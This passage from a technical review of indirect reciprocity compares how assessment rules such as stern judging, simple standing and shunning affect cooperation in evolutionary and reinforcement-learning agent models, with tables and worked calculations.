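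A larger population reduces cooperation when agents choose their own rules, but increases it under the best imposed rules. Lowering the cost of help relative to its benefit does not close the gap between free choice and imposed rules either. Strategies that help no one make up over 80 per cent of the long-run distribution, although they are only 16 of the 64 strategies. No assessment rule is much more common than the others, which makes sense in a population that mostly defects, because defectors refuse help whatever the recipient's reputation.

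### How careless judging lets defectors in

Discriminators can repel defectors directly if they all use stern judging, simple standing, image scoring or shunning, or the label-swapped version of one of these four strategies. But cooperation can still collapse indirectly, which Xu and colleagues trace through the jumps between uniform populations. The rule 1111 gives one example of how this happens.

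1. Everyone is a discriminator and uses stern judging. Most agents have good reputations and receive help.
2. One agent starts to approve of everything, but still helps only good partners. Its lenient verdicts improve other agents' reputations, while those others go on judging it by stern judging. Its own payoff hardly changes.
3. Because the two strategies earn practically the same, imitation between them is like tossing a coin. The lenient rule usually dies out, but about one time in 50 it spreads to everyone. This is neutral drift, change by chance among strategies that do equally well.
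4. Nearly everyone now has a good reputation, so discriminators help nearly everyone.
5. A defector appears. It also gets a good reputation, so it receives 5 for each act of help and gives nothing, while the others receive 5 and spend 1. Other agents copy it, and cooperation collapses.

Cooperation rises in the fourth step. About 99 per cent of agents are in good standing, and agents help in about 91 per cent of encounters, compared with 84 per cent under stern judging. Someone monitoring only how often agents help would see an improvement just before the collapse.

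A discriminator that uses stern judging can drift to 15 other assessment rules, and only three of them would keep defectors out, so this kind of change is likely. Changing back is harder, because a lone discriminator among defectors gains nothing from helping.

The process resembles the Nowak-Sigmund cycle, except that action rules drift in that cycle, whereas here every agent can remain a discriminator until the defectors arrive. Measuring the diversity of action rules would therefore give no warning.

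### Reputation as a public good

Xu and colleagues compare a reputation system to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Accurate verdicts help the whole population tell cooperators from defectors, and bad verdicts are a form of "informational pollution".

In most public-goods problems, contributors do worse than free riders because they give something up to contribute. In this model, judging doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, so careful judges earn as much as careless ones. Chance can still ruin the public good, because agents that pollute the system are not penalized. If careful judging did reduce an agent's payoff, the problem would probably be worse, since careful judges would earn less and imitation would favor careless ones.

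### Which restrictions bring cooperation back

Xu and colleagues next limited agents to two or three assessment rules, trying every possible set. Agents could still choose any of the four action rules. The table lists the sets in which agents helped in at least a fifth of encounters, leaving out duplicates that differ only by swapped labels.

| Assessment rules available | Encounters with help | Share of best imposed level |
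|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 71% | 85% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 38% | 46% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 30% | 36% |
| Stern judging, image scoring | 30% | 36% |
| Stern judging, shunning's twin (1101) | 29% | 34% |
| Simple standing, shunning | 27% | 33% |
| Stern judging, shunning, shunning's twin | 25% | 30% |
| Stern judging, shunning, image scoring | 23% | 27% |
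| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning's twin | 20% | 23% |

In the best result, agents free to switch between stern judging and simple standing cooperate almost as much as agents with a single good rule. However, a short list of permitted rules usually fails. Of the 680 possible sets (120 pairs and 560 triples), only 17 reach the table's threshold, even with the duplicates restored. Imposing a single rule on everyone usually fails too, since Xu and colleagues count only stern judging and simple standing as rules that support cooperation in that case.

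Adding a rule can also increase cooperation. The pair of stern judging and 1101 is equivalent to the pair of stern judging and shunning with the labels swapped, so it also scores 34 per cent. Adding simple standing to the pair raises the score to 46 per cent.

Xu and colleagues attribute the successful sets to similarity, because rules within them differ in only one or two digits. But it also matters which digit differs. Stern judging is one digit away from both simple standing and shunning, yet it scores 85 per cent when paired with simple standing and 34 when paired with shunning. It differs from simple standing only on helping a bad partner, which discriminators almost never do, whereas it differs from shunning on refusing a bad partner, which they do every time they meet one.

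That last digit has a large effect. If all discriminators use shunning, the earlier calculation becomes *g* = 0.912*g* + 0.01(1 − *g*), and only about 10 per cent of them have good reputations. Santos and colleagues' simulations show the same weakness: under shunning, discriminators withstand defectors, but most have bad reputations and so get little help. The figure is also about 10 per cent for image scoring, which likewise counts refusing a bad partner as bad. This helps explain why pairing stern judging with either rule gives such similar results.

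*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* adds mathematical evidence that simple standing and stern judging are close substitutes. It reports that, when reputations are public, both need the same benefit-to-cost ratio to be stable, even though stern judging is harsher towards agents that deviate.

Cooperation also depends on the labels. It reaches 46 per cent of the best level when shunning joins stern judging and simple standing, but 23 per cent when shunning's twin joins them instead. The twin is as strict as shunning in a population that honours the label "bad", but far too lenient in one that honours "good", because an agent can refuse a good partner and still be labelled good. Which label to honour is a convention in Lewis's sense, since either choice works if everyone makes it. A well-chosen restriction therefore helps partly by providing agreement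 on what the labels mean.

### How far the result reaches

This experiment bears on whether less diversity makes reputation work better. It varies the range of assessment rules while the reputation system runs throughout, so it tests the two together. The result supports a narrower claim than Franks's: restricting assessment rules helps if the remaining rules agree about the cases that discriminators often face. The study does not vary the range of action rules, and it includes no conventions like keeping left. Xu and colleagues also impose the restriction from outside rather than model a norm that agents enforce on one another, so the result doesn't show how an open system without a central authority could keep unwanted rules out.

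"Diversity" has a different meaning in this model because mutation is assumed to be rare. Franks was concerned with populations in which different strategies coexist, but here usually only one strategy is present at a time, and at most two. The agents nearly always agree on how to judge others, yet cooperation collapses because over time they come to agree on a bad rule. Xu and colleagues vary the range of rules a population can move through, so their result provides little evidence about the effects of a lasting mixture.

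They argue that more frequent exploration is unlikely to restore cooperation, since earlier work on imposed rules found that it tends to do harm. However, *Social Norms of Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, 2017) reports that high rates of random exploration increase cooperation under simple standing and image scoring. Still, more exploration alone seems unlikely to stop assessment rules from drifting. Careful and careless judges both help a defector with an undeserved good reputation, so the defector does not put careless judges at a disadvantage.

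The argument depends more on reputation being public. If agents acted on private opinions, a careless judge would waste help on defectors, so its assessment rule would affect its payoff. That alone wouldn't sustain cooperation. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) found that unconditional defection was the only stable strategy with private opinions and errors.

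The model's other assumptions favor cooperation. Reports are free, and they come from the partner, who knows best what happened. Agents never falsify reports to gain an advantage. Real rating systems lack these advantages and also face drift.

### Giving good judgment a reward

Xu and colleagues suggest that direct reciprocity, policing of reports or a population divided into groups might make up for the weakness of free choice. The strongest evidence so far is for groups. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives agents an even wider choice than Xu and colleagues did. Agents can consider the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's, both when they act and when they assess others, which makes 2,080 distinct strategies. Opinions are private, and comparing all the strategies took about 550 million simulations.

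In a single population of 50, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. Murase and Hilbe then divided a large population into groups of 50. Members played only within their own group and usually copied one another, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates. The most successful strategy used an assessment rule under which helping is always good and refusing is bad unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient.

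Dividing agents into groups lets an assessment rule affect payoffs, which it does not do in Xu and colleagues' model. A group that judges well cooperates more and earns more, so outsiders are more likely to copy its members. *Stern-Judging* uses a similar process, in which each tribe has a single assessment rule and competition between tribes leads to the stern-judging rule.

Murase and Hilbe's result also goes against a simple preference for uniformity. Each group is usually uniform, but cooperation depends on differences between groups. A few groups of defectors survive, and they stop unconditional cooperators from drifting into every other group. With few groups, cooperation fails. Limiting agents to the simpler strategies, which ignore the donor's own reputation, also reduces cooperation, usually to below 50 per cent, because it excludes the most effective strategies.

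The work on policing and on the costs of judging generally keeps the assessment rule fixed, so it offers only indirect evidence about free choice. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, charge agents a fee *k* to support the assessment system. Without a penalty, discriminators that avoid the fee always earn *k* more than those that pay, so payers disappear and the system collapses. Sasaki and colleagues' remedy is to label those who don't pay "nasty", and to have discriminators refuse them help. If *e* is the chance that an intended act of help fails, a population of payers can then resist a few evaders under simple standing or stern judging when

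(1 − *e*)(*b* − *c*)/(1 + *e*) > *k*.

With Xu and colleagues' payoffs and execution errors, the left-hand side is about 3.4 times the cost of an act of help, so the population can support an expensive system. The condition applies only once payers are common. In Sasaki and colleagues' example, with a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 1 and a fee of 0.3, about 61.5 per cent of possible starting mixtures lead to a population of payers.

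Even with this remedy, an agent could pay the fee but keep helping nasty partners that are otherwise in good standing. While nobody evades the fee, such an agent earns as much as everyone else, so its strategy can spread by drift and leave the system unprotected. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their preliminary results suggest that occasional errors would solve it. Undeserved nasty labels would regularly lead lenient agents to act differently from the others, which would put the lenient ones at a disadvantage.

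*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) assigns the judging to a tax-funded institution, which uses stern judging and broadcasts the results. A rational population would pay at most the whole gain from the cooperation that the institution makes possible, and the tax is a fraction *r* of that gain. The institution audits agents and gives tax evaders a bad reputation. Discriminators that evade the tax cannot spread if the chance of being caught exceeds *r*, so a tax that takes 30 per cent of the gain requires audits that catch more than 30 per cent of evaders each round. Kessinger and Plotkin also calculate how often auditors must check the judges to stop them from selling good reputations. This is the closest of these proposals to policing verdicts, but it takes away ordinary agents' freedom to judge, so their assessment rules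 cannot drift.

A less centralised approach is to reward agents for reporting. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, models recipients that decide whether to give up some payoff to report what the donor did, and donors that can anticipate this decision. An agent known to report may then receive more help, which can make up for the loss. Cooperation survives only under stern judging and simple standing, and only when the recipient gives up little to report and donors predict reporting accurately. The recipient chooses whether to report, but a shared rule determines how the report affects the donor's reputation.

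Radzvilavicius and colleagues let agents choose between judging others themselves and accepting a public institution's verdicts. Following the institution can spread by imitation because it affects an agent's own payoff, unlike the choice of assessment rule in Xu and colleagues' model. They found that shunning can support as much cooperation as stern judging if the institution has at least two members and accepts a good verdict from any of them. In Xu and colleagues' model, one partner decides each new reputation. Combining several verdicts might make that population less vulnerable to rules like shunning, though accepting any single good verdict would do little against a rule that approves of defectors.

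An agent's verdicts may also affect its own payoff through a long chain of other agents' reputations and decisions. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a learning method that traces this chain. A single learner, surrounded by agents with fixed strategies, learned both how to act and how to rate others, and achieved 99 per cent of the payoff expected under full cooperation. Standard learning methods settled on the same output in every situation. The incentive may therefore exist but be too faint to detect for agents that only compare total payoffs, as Xu and colleagues' agents do.

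None of these studies combines a free choice of assessment rules with audits of individual verdicts. If audits were added to Xu and colleagues' model, they could give an agent a bad reputation whenever its verdict departed from stern judging. Careless judges would then receive less help than careful ones, which would end the neutrality that lets bad rules spread. Someone would also have to choose the standard and carry out the audits, and Sasaki and colleagues' example suggests that agents might then drift towards ignoring the auditors' labels.

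## Populations in which several judging rules compete

Xu and colleagues' agents almost always shared one assessment rule at a time. Two other models put several rules into one population, with seemingly conflicting results. In one, a single rule takes over, usually stern judging. In the other, four lenient rules come to coexist and agents help in 98 per cent of encounters, but cooperation never starts if either of two stricter or simpler rules is missing. Both models are relevant to whether reputation works better with less diversity of assessment rules, and both use a reputation system throughout.

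### Groups that share their opinions

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) divides a population into "gossip groups". Members of a group use the same assessment rule and share the same opinion of each agent, including outsiders. Two groups that use the same rule may still hold different opinions, because each makes its own observations and mistakes.

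1. Every agent plays the donation game with every other agent, once as donor and once as recipient. All are discriminators, and each acts on its own group's opinion of the recipient.
2. Each group picks one of an agent's acts as donor at random and judges it, using the group's rule and its opinion of the recipient. Two per cent of intended acts of help fail, and 2 per cent of verdicts are wrong.
3. Once reputations have settled, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. The more the other earns, the likelier the agent is to join its group, and it then takes on that group's rule and all its opinions.

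The third step distinguishes this model from that of Xu and colleagues, in which careless and careful judges earned the same payoff. Here an agent's group determines whom the agent helps, so the agent's choice of group affects its payoff.

Suppose the two groups are the same size. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the share of its own members that each group considers good. Let *r*₁ be the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and *r*₂ the share of group 2 that group 1 considers good. Group 1 then grows if

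(*b* − *c*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*b* + *c*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂) > 0.

The first term compares what the groups earn from dealings among their own members. The second measures one-sided help between the groups. When a member of group 2 helps a member of group 1 and gets nothing back, group 1 gains *b* and group 2 loses *c*, so the difference in earnings shifts by *b* + *c* in group 1's favor. The table shows the opinions that form when stern judgers face an equally large rival group.

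| Rival's rule | Stern judgers' good opinion of themselves | Rivals' good opinion of themselves | Stern judgers' good opinion of rivals | Rivals' good opinion of stern judgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple standing** | 96% | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| **Image scoring** | 96% | 73% | 65% | 78% |
| **Shunning** | 97% | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| **Stern judging** | 97% | 97% | 47% | 47% |

Against simple standing, the first term is zero and the second is 0.08(*b* + *c*), so the stern judgers grow. They do better because the other group is more generous to them than they are to it. Against shunning, the stern judgers give more than they get, but they cooperate far more among themselves than the shunners do. The formula becomes 0.87(*b* − *c*) − 0.29(*b* + *c*), which is positive once *b* exceeds about twice *c*. This agrees with the one exception Kessinger and colleagues report among the four rules, that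 shunning has the advantage at *b* = 2*c*.

The outcome depends on the groups' initial sizes, except that stern judging and simple standing can displace image scoring from any starting share. Otherwise, each rule has a tipping point. A group that starts above it grows until it includes everyone, and one that starts below it disappears. If both groups use the same rule, the tipping point is normally one half, because members of the larger group share their opinions with more of the agents they meet and so waste less help. Stern judging usually has a tipping point below one half, so it can win from a minority, though not from just a few agents.

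A bad rule can also win if it starts with enough followers. By the model's formulas, discriminators in a single shunning group help in only about a third of encounters. When *b* is ten times *c*, stern judging and simple standing can displace shunning even if shunners start as up to 80 per cent of the population, but shunners take over if they start well above that share.

Kessinger and colleagues' main analysis of competing groups leaves out defectors. With *b* = 2*c*, a growing group of shunners would pass through a stage at which defectors could invade. Jiang and colleagues' model adds a natural resource to competing groups. They found that lenient rules can do well when the resource is scarce and fixed, but only strictly discriminating rules last when the agents' behaviour changes the resource.

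### What separate groups do to cooperation

While groups compete, agents help less than they would in a united population. Based on the table, equal groups of stern judgers and simple-standing judges would help in about 86 per cent of encounters. Two equal groups of stern judgers would help in only about 71 per cent, although all their members use the same rule. Each group considers 97 per cent of its own members good but only 47 per cent of the other group's, an average of 72 per cent, and some acts of help fail. Kessinger and colleagues put the figure for a single group at 93 per cent.

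In a separate analysis, they fixed the groups and let agents switch between discriminating, always helping and never helping. With *b* = 2*c*, stern-judging discriminators can keep defectors out only if agents consider at least 67 per cent of the population good on average. With two groups, the average just reaches this threshold. Solving the model's equations for three equal groups gives about 65 per cent, so defectors can invade. Under simple standing, discriminators can resist defectors with any number of groups.

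Insularity, which Kessinger and colleagues model as a lower chance that members of different groups interact, reduces the problem. Insular agents more often meet agents who share their opinions, but they don't favour their own group when deciding whom to help. Strong insularity let stern judging sustain cooperation with as many as five groups, though it did little for shunning. It also strengthened stern judging against every rival rule.

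Insular agents have fewer dealings with outsiders. If *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, a member of one of the two stern-judging groups gains on average about 3.8 from an encounter within its group and 1.8 from one with an outsider. Skipping encounters with outsiders therefore raises the agent's average payoff per encounter but lowers its total. The model uses the average, so it doesn't count missed encounters as a loss. This probably contributes to another result, that more insular agents can always invade a less insular population unless dealings with outsiders are especially rewarding. Insularity would be less attractive in an open system, where an agent may need a file or a route that only an outsider has.

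### Removing one rule at a time

Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017), in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, start with the same 16 assessment rules as Xu and colleagues. They remove one rule from the population and see whether cooperation still evolves, much as geneticists disable a gene and look for changes in the animal to learn what the gene does.

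The simulation has 500 agents, each with its own rule and its own opinion of everyone else. All are discriminators, so an agent whose rule rates everyone as bad is in effect a defector, and one whose rule rates everyone as good helps unconditionally. After 500 rounds, agents form new rules from those of two "parents", and high earners are more likely to be chosen as parents. Each of the four judgments in a rule comes from one of the parents and has a 1 per cent chance of flipping. If this produces the banned rule, the program replaces it with one of the other 15 at random.

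The table gives the average level of cooperation after 1,000 generations in 50 runs, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. In the runs with errors, agents misjudged 0.1 per cent of acts and did the opposite of what they intended 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Rule removed | Cooperation without errors | Cooperation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| **Shunning** | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| **Image scoring** | 2.3% | 2.2% |
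| **Simple standing** | 41.2% | 5.5% |
| **Stern judging** | 12.0% | 61.6% |
| **Everyone is good** | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| **Everyone is bad** | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| **Any one of the other ten** | 92–98% | 92–98% |

Yamamoto and colleagues call a rule indispensable if cooperation stays below 10 per cent without it. Shunning and image scoring are indispensable with or without errors, and simple standing is indispensable with errors. Some of the intermediate averages combine two very different outcomes. For example, when stern judging is removed and there are errors, the spread of results is consistent with about 31 runs with almost full cooperation and 19 with almost none.

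Shunning and image scoring, the two rules that are always indispensable, nearly disappear or become less common than their rivals once cooperation is established. With errors, shunning ends at 0.2 per cent of the population and image scoring at 15 per cent. The two rules matter in the early stages, when most agents defect and most have bad reputations. A defector then spends much of its time refusing to help partners with bad reputations. Stern judging and simple standing both count these refusals as good, so agents that use those rules would end up helping defectors. Shunning and image scoring count every refusal as bad, so defectors cannot earn a good reputation this way.

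In a typical run without errors, shunners drive out the defectors, and stern judgers then displace the shunners as cooperation rises sharply. Simple standing becomes the most common rule next, followed by the rule that everyone is good. The most common rule changed in exactly this order in 31 of 50 runs without errors, but in only seven runs with errors. Shunners can't beat the defectors without image scoring. One likely reason is that few agents can earn a good reputation from shunners, whereas image scorers reward any act of help.

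Some diversity of assessment rules may therefore be needed to reach cooperation, because the rules that work against defectors are poor at sustaining help afterwards. But the experiment doesn't show that variety is useful in itself, since removing any one of ten of the 16 rules had little effect. Banning a rule that would have become common also forces the program to give many agents random rules, which could itself disrupt cooperation. This may explain part of the damage from removing "everyone is good", which a third of the population would otherwise have used.

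Xu and colleagues' best restricted population had only stern judging and simple standing, so it had neither of the indispensable rules. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that those rules are indispensable, because Xu and colleagues excluded all 14 other rules, including the careless ones, and their population of 50 could leave defection by chance.

### Why one model ends in uniformity and the other in a mixture

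When errors occur, four rules make up 96 per cent of Yamamoto and colleagues' final population. "Everyone is good" accounts for 34 per cent, a rule under which only refusing a bad partner counts as bad for 27, simple standing for 20, and image scoring for 15. Under all four, any act of help counts as good. They differ only in how refusals are judged, and refusals are rare when agents help 98 per cent of the time.

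The mixture can also keep defectors out. A defector that refuses to help good partners keeps a good reputation among users of the first and last of these rules, who make up 61 per cent of the population. It therefore receives about 0.61 × 5 = 3.1 per encounter, while an agent that helps and receives help gets about 4. By this rough calculation, defectors would earn more than helpers only if more than 80 per cent of the population used those two rules.

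| | Kessinger and colleagues | Yamamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinions** | Shared within a group | Private |
| **Errors** | 2% of each kind | None, or 0.1% of each kind |
| **Defectors** | Absent while groups compete | Present from the start |
| **What agents copy** | A group's rule and all its opinions | Each of four judgments separately, with mutation |
| **Result** | One rule takes over | Four lenient rules coexist |

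Private opinions help explain which rules do well. When Kessinger and colleagues replaced group opinions with private ones, stern judging performed poorly and simple standing beat the other three rules over a range of benefits. This is consistent with the knockout study, where stern judging fell to 0.5 per cent of the final population when there were errors.

Errors affect whether rules can coexist. Kessinger and colleagues point out that two earlier models with lasting mixtures had no errors of assessment. In a population of discriminators that never makes mistakes, everyone is judged good and gets help, so no rule earns more than another. Errors create situations in which the rules lead to different behaviour, so one can outcompete the rest. The knockout study's error rate of 0.1 per cent creates few such situations. Mutation also gives about 4 per cent of agents an altered rule in every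 generation, which probably helps to maintain the mixture.

The two studies differ over strict rules mostly because their starting populations differ. Kessinger and colleagues begin with a population of discriminators, so their result shows which rule wins once cooperation is possible. In Yamamoto and colleagues' model, the agents must first make cooperation possible. A designer who can supply all the initial agents faces the first situation, while one who releases a few cooperative agents among defectors faces the second.

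### The same rule can produce different opinions

When observers keep their opinions private, one mistake can spread even if they all use the same rule. Suppose observers X and Y both use stern judging and agree about everyone except agent A, whom Y has mistakenly rated as bad. B then helps A. X considers A good and so rates B as good, while Y considers A bad and so rates B as bad. When C refuses to help B, X rates C as bad and Y rates C as good. Both observers have applied the rule correctly since the first mistake, but they now disagree about three agents.

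Under stern judging, observers who disagree about a recipient will disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor does, unless one of them makes another mistake. If each misjudges 2 per cent of acts, the chance that exactly one of them errs is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039. When they disagree about a share *d* of the population, the share after everyone's reputation has been updated once is

*d*′ = 0.961*d* + 0.039(1 − *d*).

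The value of *d* stops changing only at ½. Observers who start in complete agreement disagree about 40 per cent of agents after some 20 updates, and eventually they agree no more often than they would by chance. A lower error rate delays this but doesn't prevent it. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, proved that reputations under the standard rules settle at the same levels wherever they begin, as long as the mix of action rules stays fixed. Initial agreement therefore doesn't prevent disagreement in the long run.

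Simple standing limits the damage, because X and Y would both have approved of B's help for A. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) gives an agreement measure of 0.5 for stern judging and about 0.98 for simple standing when everyone observes the same acts and judges them privately. At 0.5, stern judging is unstable no matter how large the benefit of help.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) extended the analysis to the "leading eight", the assessment rules that earlier work had found could sustain cooperation when reputations are public. Observers using these rules can also consider the donor's previous reputation. Under all eight rules, observers approve of helping a good partner, condemn refusing one, and approve when a good donor refuses a bad partner. The rules differ in the three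 remaining cases, each of which can be judged either way, giving 2³ = 8 rules. Two of those cases determine how well a rule works when opinions are private.

| A good donor helps a bad partner | A bad donor helps a bad partner | Rules | Cooperation with few assessment errors | Resistance to other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Either | Four, including simple standing | Almost full | Keeps defectors out, but lets in unconditional cooperators when help is very valuable |
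| Bad | Good | Two | About 80% | Stable over a wider range of benefits |
| Bad | Bad | Two, including stern judging | Half or less | Weak against defectors |

Approving of help for bad partners stops disagreements from spreading, but it gives unconditional cooperators an advantage. Suppose observers make assessment errors at a low rate *e* and help never fails. Under simple standing, about 1 − 2*e* of observers consider a discriminator good, compared with 1 − *e* for an unconditional cooperator. The cooperator therefore receives *eb* more per encounter but spends 2*ec* more, because it helps the agents that a discriminator would refuse. It does better whenever *b* is more than twice *c*, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where *b* is five times *c*.

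Cooperation can survive some invasion by unconditional cooperators. In Kessinger and colleagues' analysis, a population that uses simple standing and has many separate groups settles into a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators. Stern judging does not produce such a mixture. The other rule in the bottom row, "judging", resists defectors only if *b* is more than about five to ten times *c*. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that this rule splits a population into many mutually hostile groups.

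Agents can restore agreement by sharing verdicts, without changing their judging rules. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) describes a system in which one agent at a time observes an act and shares its verdict with everyone. If the verdict is wrong, everyone holds the same wrong opinion, so the mistake doesn't cause disagreement. For stern judging, sharing verdicts promotes cooperation more than making the assessment rules uniform does.

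### When uniform behaviour is the worst outcome

Diversity of conventions raises a different problem, because some tasks, such as sharing out visits to the El Farol bar, require agents to act differently from one another. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version of the bar problem in which an agent receives a payoff of 1 for staying at home. The payoff for going is 10 if fewer than 70 per cent of agents attend and −2 otherwise.

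With 100 agents, the average payoff is highest when 69 go, at (69 × 10 + 31 × 1)/100 = 7.2. It is 1 if everyone stays at home and −2, the lowest possible, if everyone goes. The harm comes from agents acting alike on the same night, which a shared rule doesn't always cause. For example, if each agent independently went with probability 0.6, the average would be about 6.2.

Shared expectations can defeat themselves. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains that if everyone expects a bar to be crowded, it will be empty, and vice versa. In Brian Arthur's simulations with 100 agents and 60 seats, agents used different rules to predict attendance, which fluctuated around 60. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), this variety of rules keeps attendance from locking into wasteful cycles. *Competition,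 efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* found that agents with access to the highest-scoring strategies did worse than the others because they acted together.

None of these El Farol models includes reputation, so they test conventions alone. They still matter to Franks's hypothesis because a system that made its agents uniform to improve their judgments of one another could do worse at sharing out bandwidth, servers or roles.

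Griffiths and Luck, in *Norm Diversity and Emergence in Tag-Based Cooperation*, give a second reason to keep several norms: if one collapses, agents can join another that already works. They study tags, which are visible marks like coloured hats. Each agent has a tag and a tolerance, both numbers that start between 0 and 1, and donates when its tag differs from the recipient's by no more than its tolerance. After each generation, each agent copies the tag and tolerance of a randomly chosen agent if that agent has done better. Griffiths and Luck treat agents with the same tag as a group with its own norm. In the terms used here, a tag is closer to a convention, since no agent is obliged to keep it.

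The simulations have 100 agents with ten neighbours each, and 30 per cent are cheaters that accept donations but never give any. Griffiths and Luck test two remedies:

- **Context assessment.** An agent works out how often its neighbours have donated and becomes more generous in a cooperative neighbourhood.
- **Rewiring.** An agent drops the less cooperative half of its neighbours and asks the better half to recommend replacements. Griffiths and Luck compare this to a simple reputation mechanism.

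The table gives results for populations in which tags rarely mutate and for less stable ones in which they mutate ten times as often.

| Method | Donation rate, stable | Tags, stable | Donation rate, unstable | Tags, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags alone | 20.4% | 35.8 | 3.2% | 79.2 |
| Context assessment | 47.5% | 3.7 | 42.9% | 12.1 |
| Rewiring | 57.0% | 11.9 | 49.8% | 16.8 |
| Both | 68.6% | 4.4 | 63.1% | 10.4 |

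Rewiring left three times as many tags in the stable population as context assessment did, yet agents donated more often under rewiring. Cooperation therefore doesn't always increase as the number of conventions falls. Cooperation was low when there were too many tags, but when 100 agents have 79 tags, most tags belong to only one agent each and hardly count as conventions.

This study comes close to testing reputation and conventions together, because it adds information about neighbours' records to a population with several conventions. However, Griffiths and Luck count the tags each method produces instead of varying the number of tags, so they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of better information. They also don't test whether a population with spare conventions recovers faster when one collapses. The donation rate doesn't show who benefits. If cheaters remain at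 30 per cent, donations can't exceed 70 per cent, so a rate of 68.6 per cent means that honest agents help almost every neighbour they meet, including any cheaters.

### Which differences do harm

Reputation works least well when agents disagree about the same individual. A mix of assessment rules is harmful when it often causes such disagreements, as it does with stern judging and shunning. It can be harmless when the rules differ only on rare acts, and it may be necessary while defectors are still common.

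When agents follow different action rules, unconditional cooperators can open the way to defectors, but a stable mixture that includes defectors is also possible. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2023) models agents that help anyone after receiving help, and otherwise help only those with good reputations. Under one public assessment rule that rewards passing help on, these agents coexist with defectors. Without errors, their share is (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*), which is three quarters when *b* is five times *c*, and agents help in about 70 per cent of encounters. Agents that pass help on but never reward others for doing so can still invade the mixture.

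Differences in convention need not affect reputations if observers can recognise cooperation in an unfamiliar form. Suppose two groups of delivery robots use different signals to accept a request. When a robot from one group accepts, an observer that knows only the other group's signal could record a refusal. The two groups would then form conflicting opinions of the robot even if they used the same assessment rule. None of these models includes this kind of mistake, so they do not show how much a common convention would improve reputations by preventing it.

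## Reinforcement learners that must agree on what a reputation means

In most of the models described so far, agents copy complete strategies from agents that earn more, whereas reinforcement learners learn from their own rewards. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that such learners face two coordination problems when they use a reputation system. They must agree on what the labels "good" and "bad" mean, that is, which label entitles an agent to receive help. They must also agree on which acts earn which label.

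### Why the meaning of the labels matters

Agents can fail to agree on what reputation labels mean even when a central authority assigns them by a good rule such as stern judging. The following calculation is not in the paper and ignores errors. Suppose a share *x* of the population, camp 1, helps only agents labelled 1, and the rest, camp 0, help only agents labelled 0. Members of camp 1 always earn the label 1, because they help those who have it and refuse those who don't. Members of camp 0 do the reverse and always earn the label 0. Each camp therefore helps only its own members.

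If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, a member of camp 1 earns 4*x* per encounter on average and a member of camp 0 earns 4(1 − *x*). An agent therefore earns more in the larger camp, whichever label that camp honours.

Disagreement about the labels reduces helping and lets defectors invade. In an evenly split population, agents help half the time and earn 2 per encounter, while a lone defector earns 2.5. The defector gets the label 0 when it refuses a member of camp 1 and the label 1 when it refuses a member of camp 0, so half of the agents it meets next mistake it for a member of their own camp. Members of the larger camp earn more than the defector only if their camp includes more than 60 per cent of the population.

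### How often the learners fail

Anastassacos and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here, reputations define the situation, and the actions are to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, receiving a payoff *r* and arriving in situation *s*′, the agent updates its estimate:

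*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.01 × [*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The "max" term is the value of the best action in the new situation, so the agent takes future payoffs into account. The agent acts at random one time in ten and otherwise picks the action with the higher estimate.

Ten such agents met random partners over 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. A central authority labelled them by stern judging and made one mistake in a thousand. The learners cooperated hardly more than under a useless rule when help was worth five times its cost, and reached only about 40 per cent of the possible cooperation when it was worth ten times its cost. Evolutionary models with the same rule and about ten agents had predicted 70 per cent or more when help was worth five times its cost.

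Stern judging makes cooperation stable once it exists, but universal defection is stable too. If nobody helps anyone, a good reputation brings no reward, so a learner has no reason to earn one.

### Seeding the population

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labelled good. They also tested a second remedy, an "introspective" reward that mixes an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself. The table includes results for both remedies when help was worth five times what the helper gave up.

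| Who awards the labels | Fixed agents | Introspective reward | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | None | No | Hardly any |
| Central authority | 20% | No | Sudden shift to reliable cooperation |
| Central authority | None | Yes | Up to 75% |
| Central authority | 5% | Yes | At least 90% |
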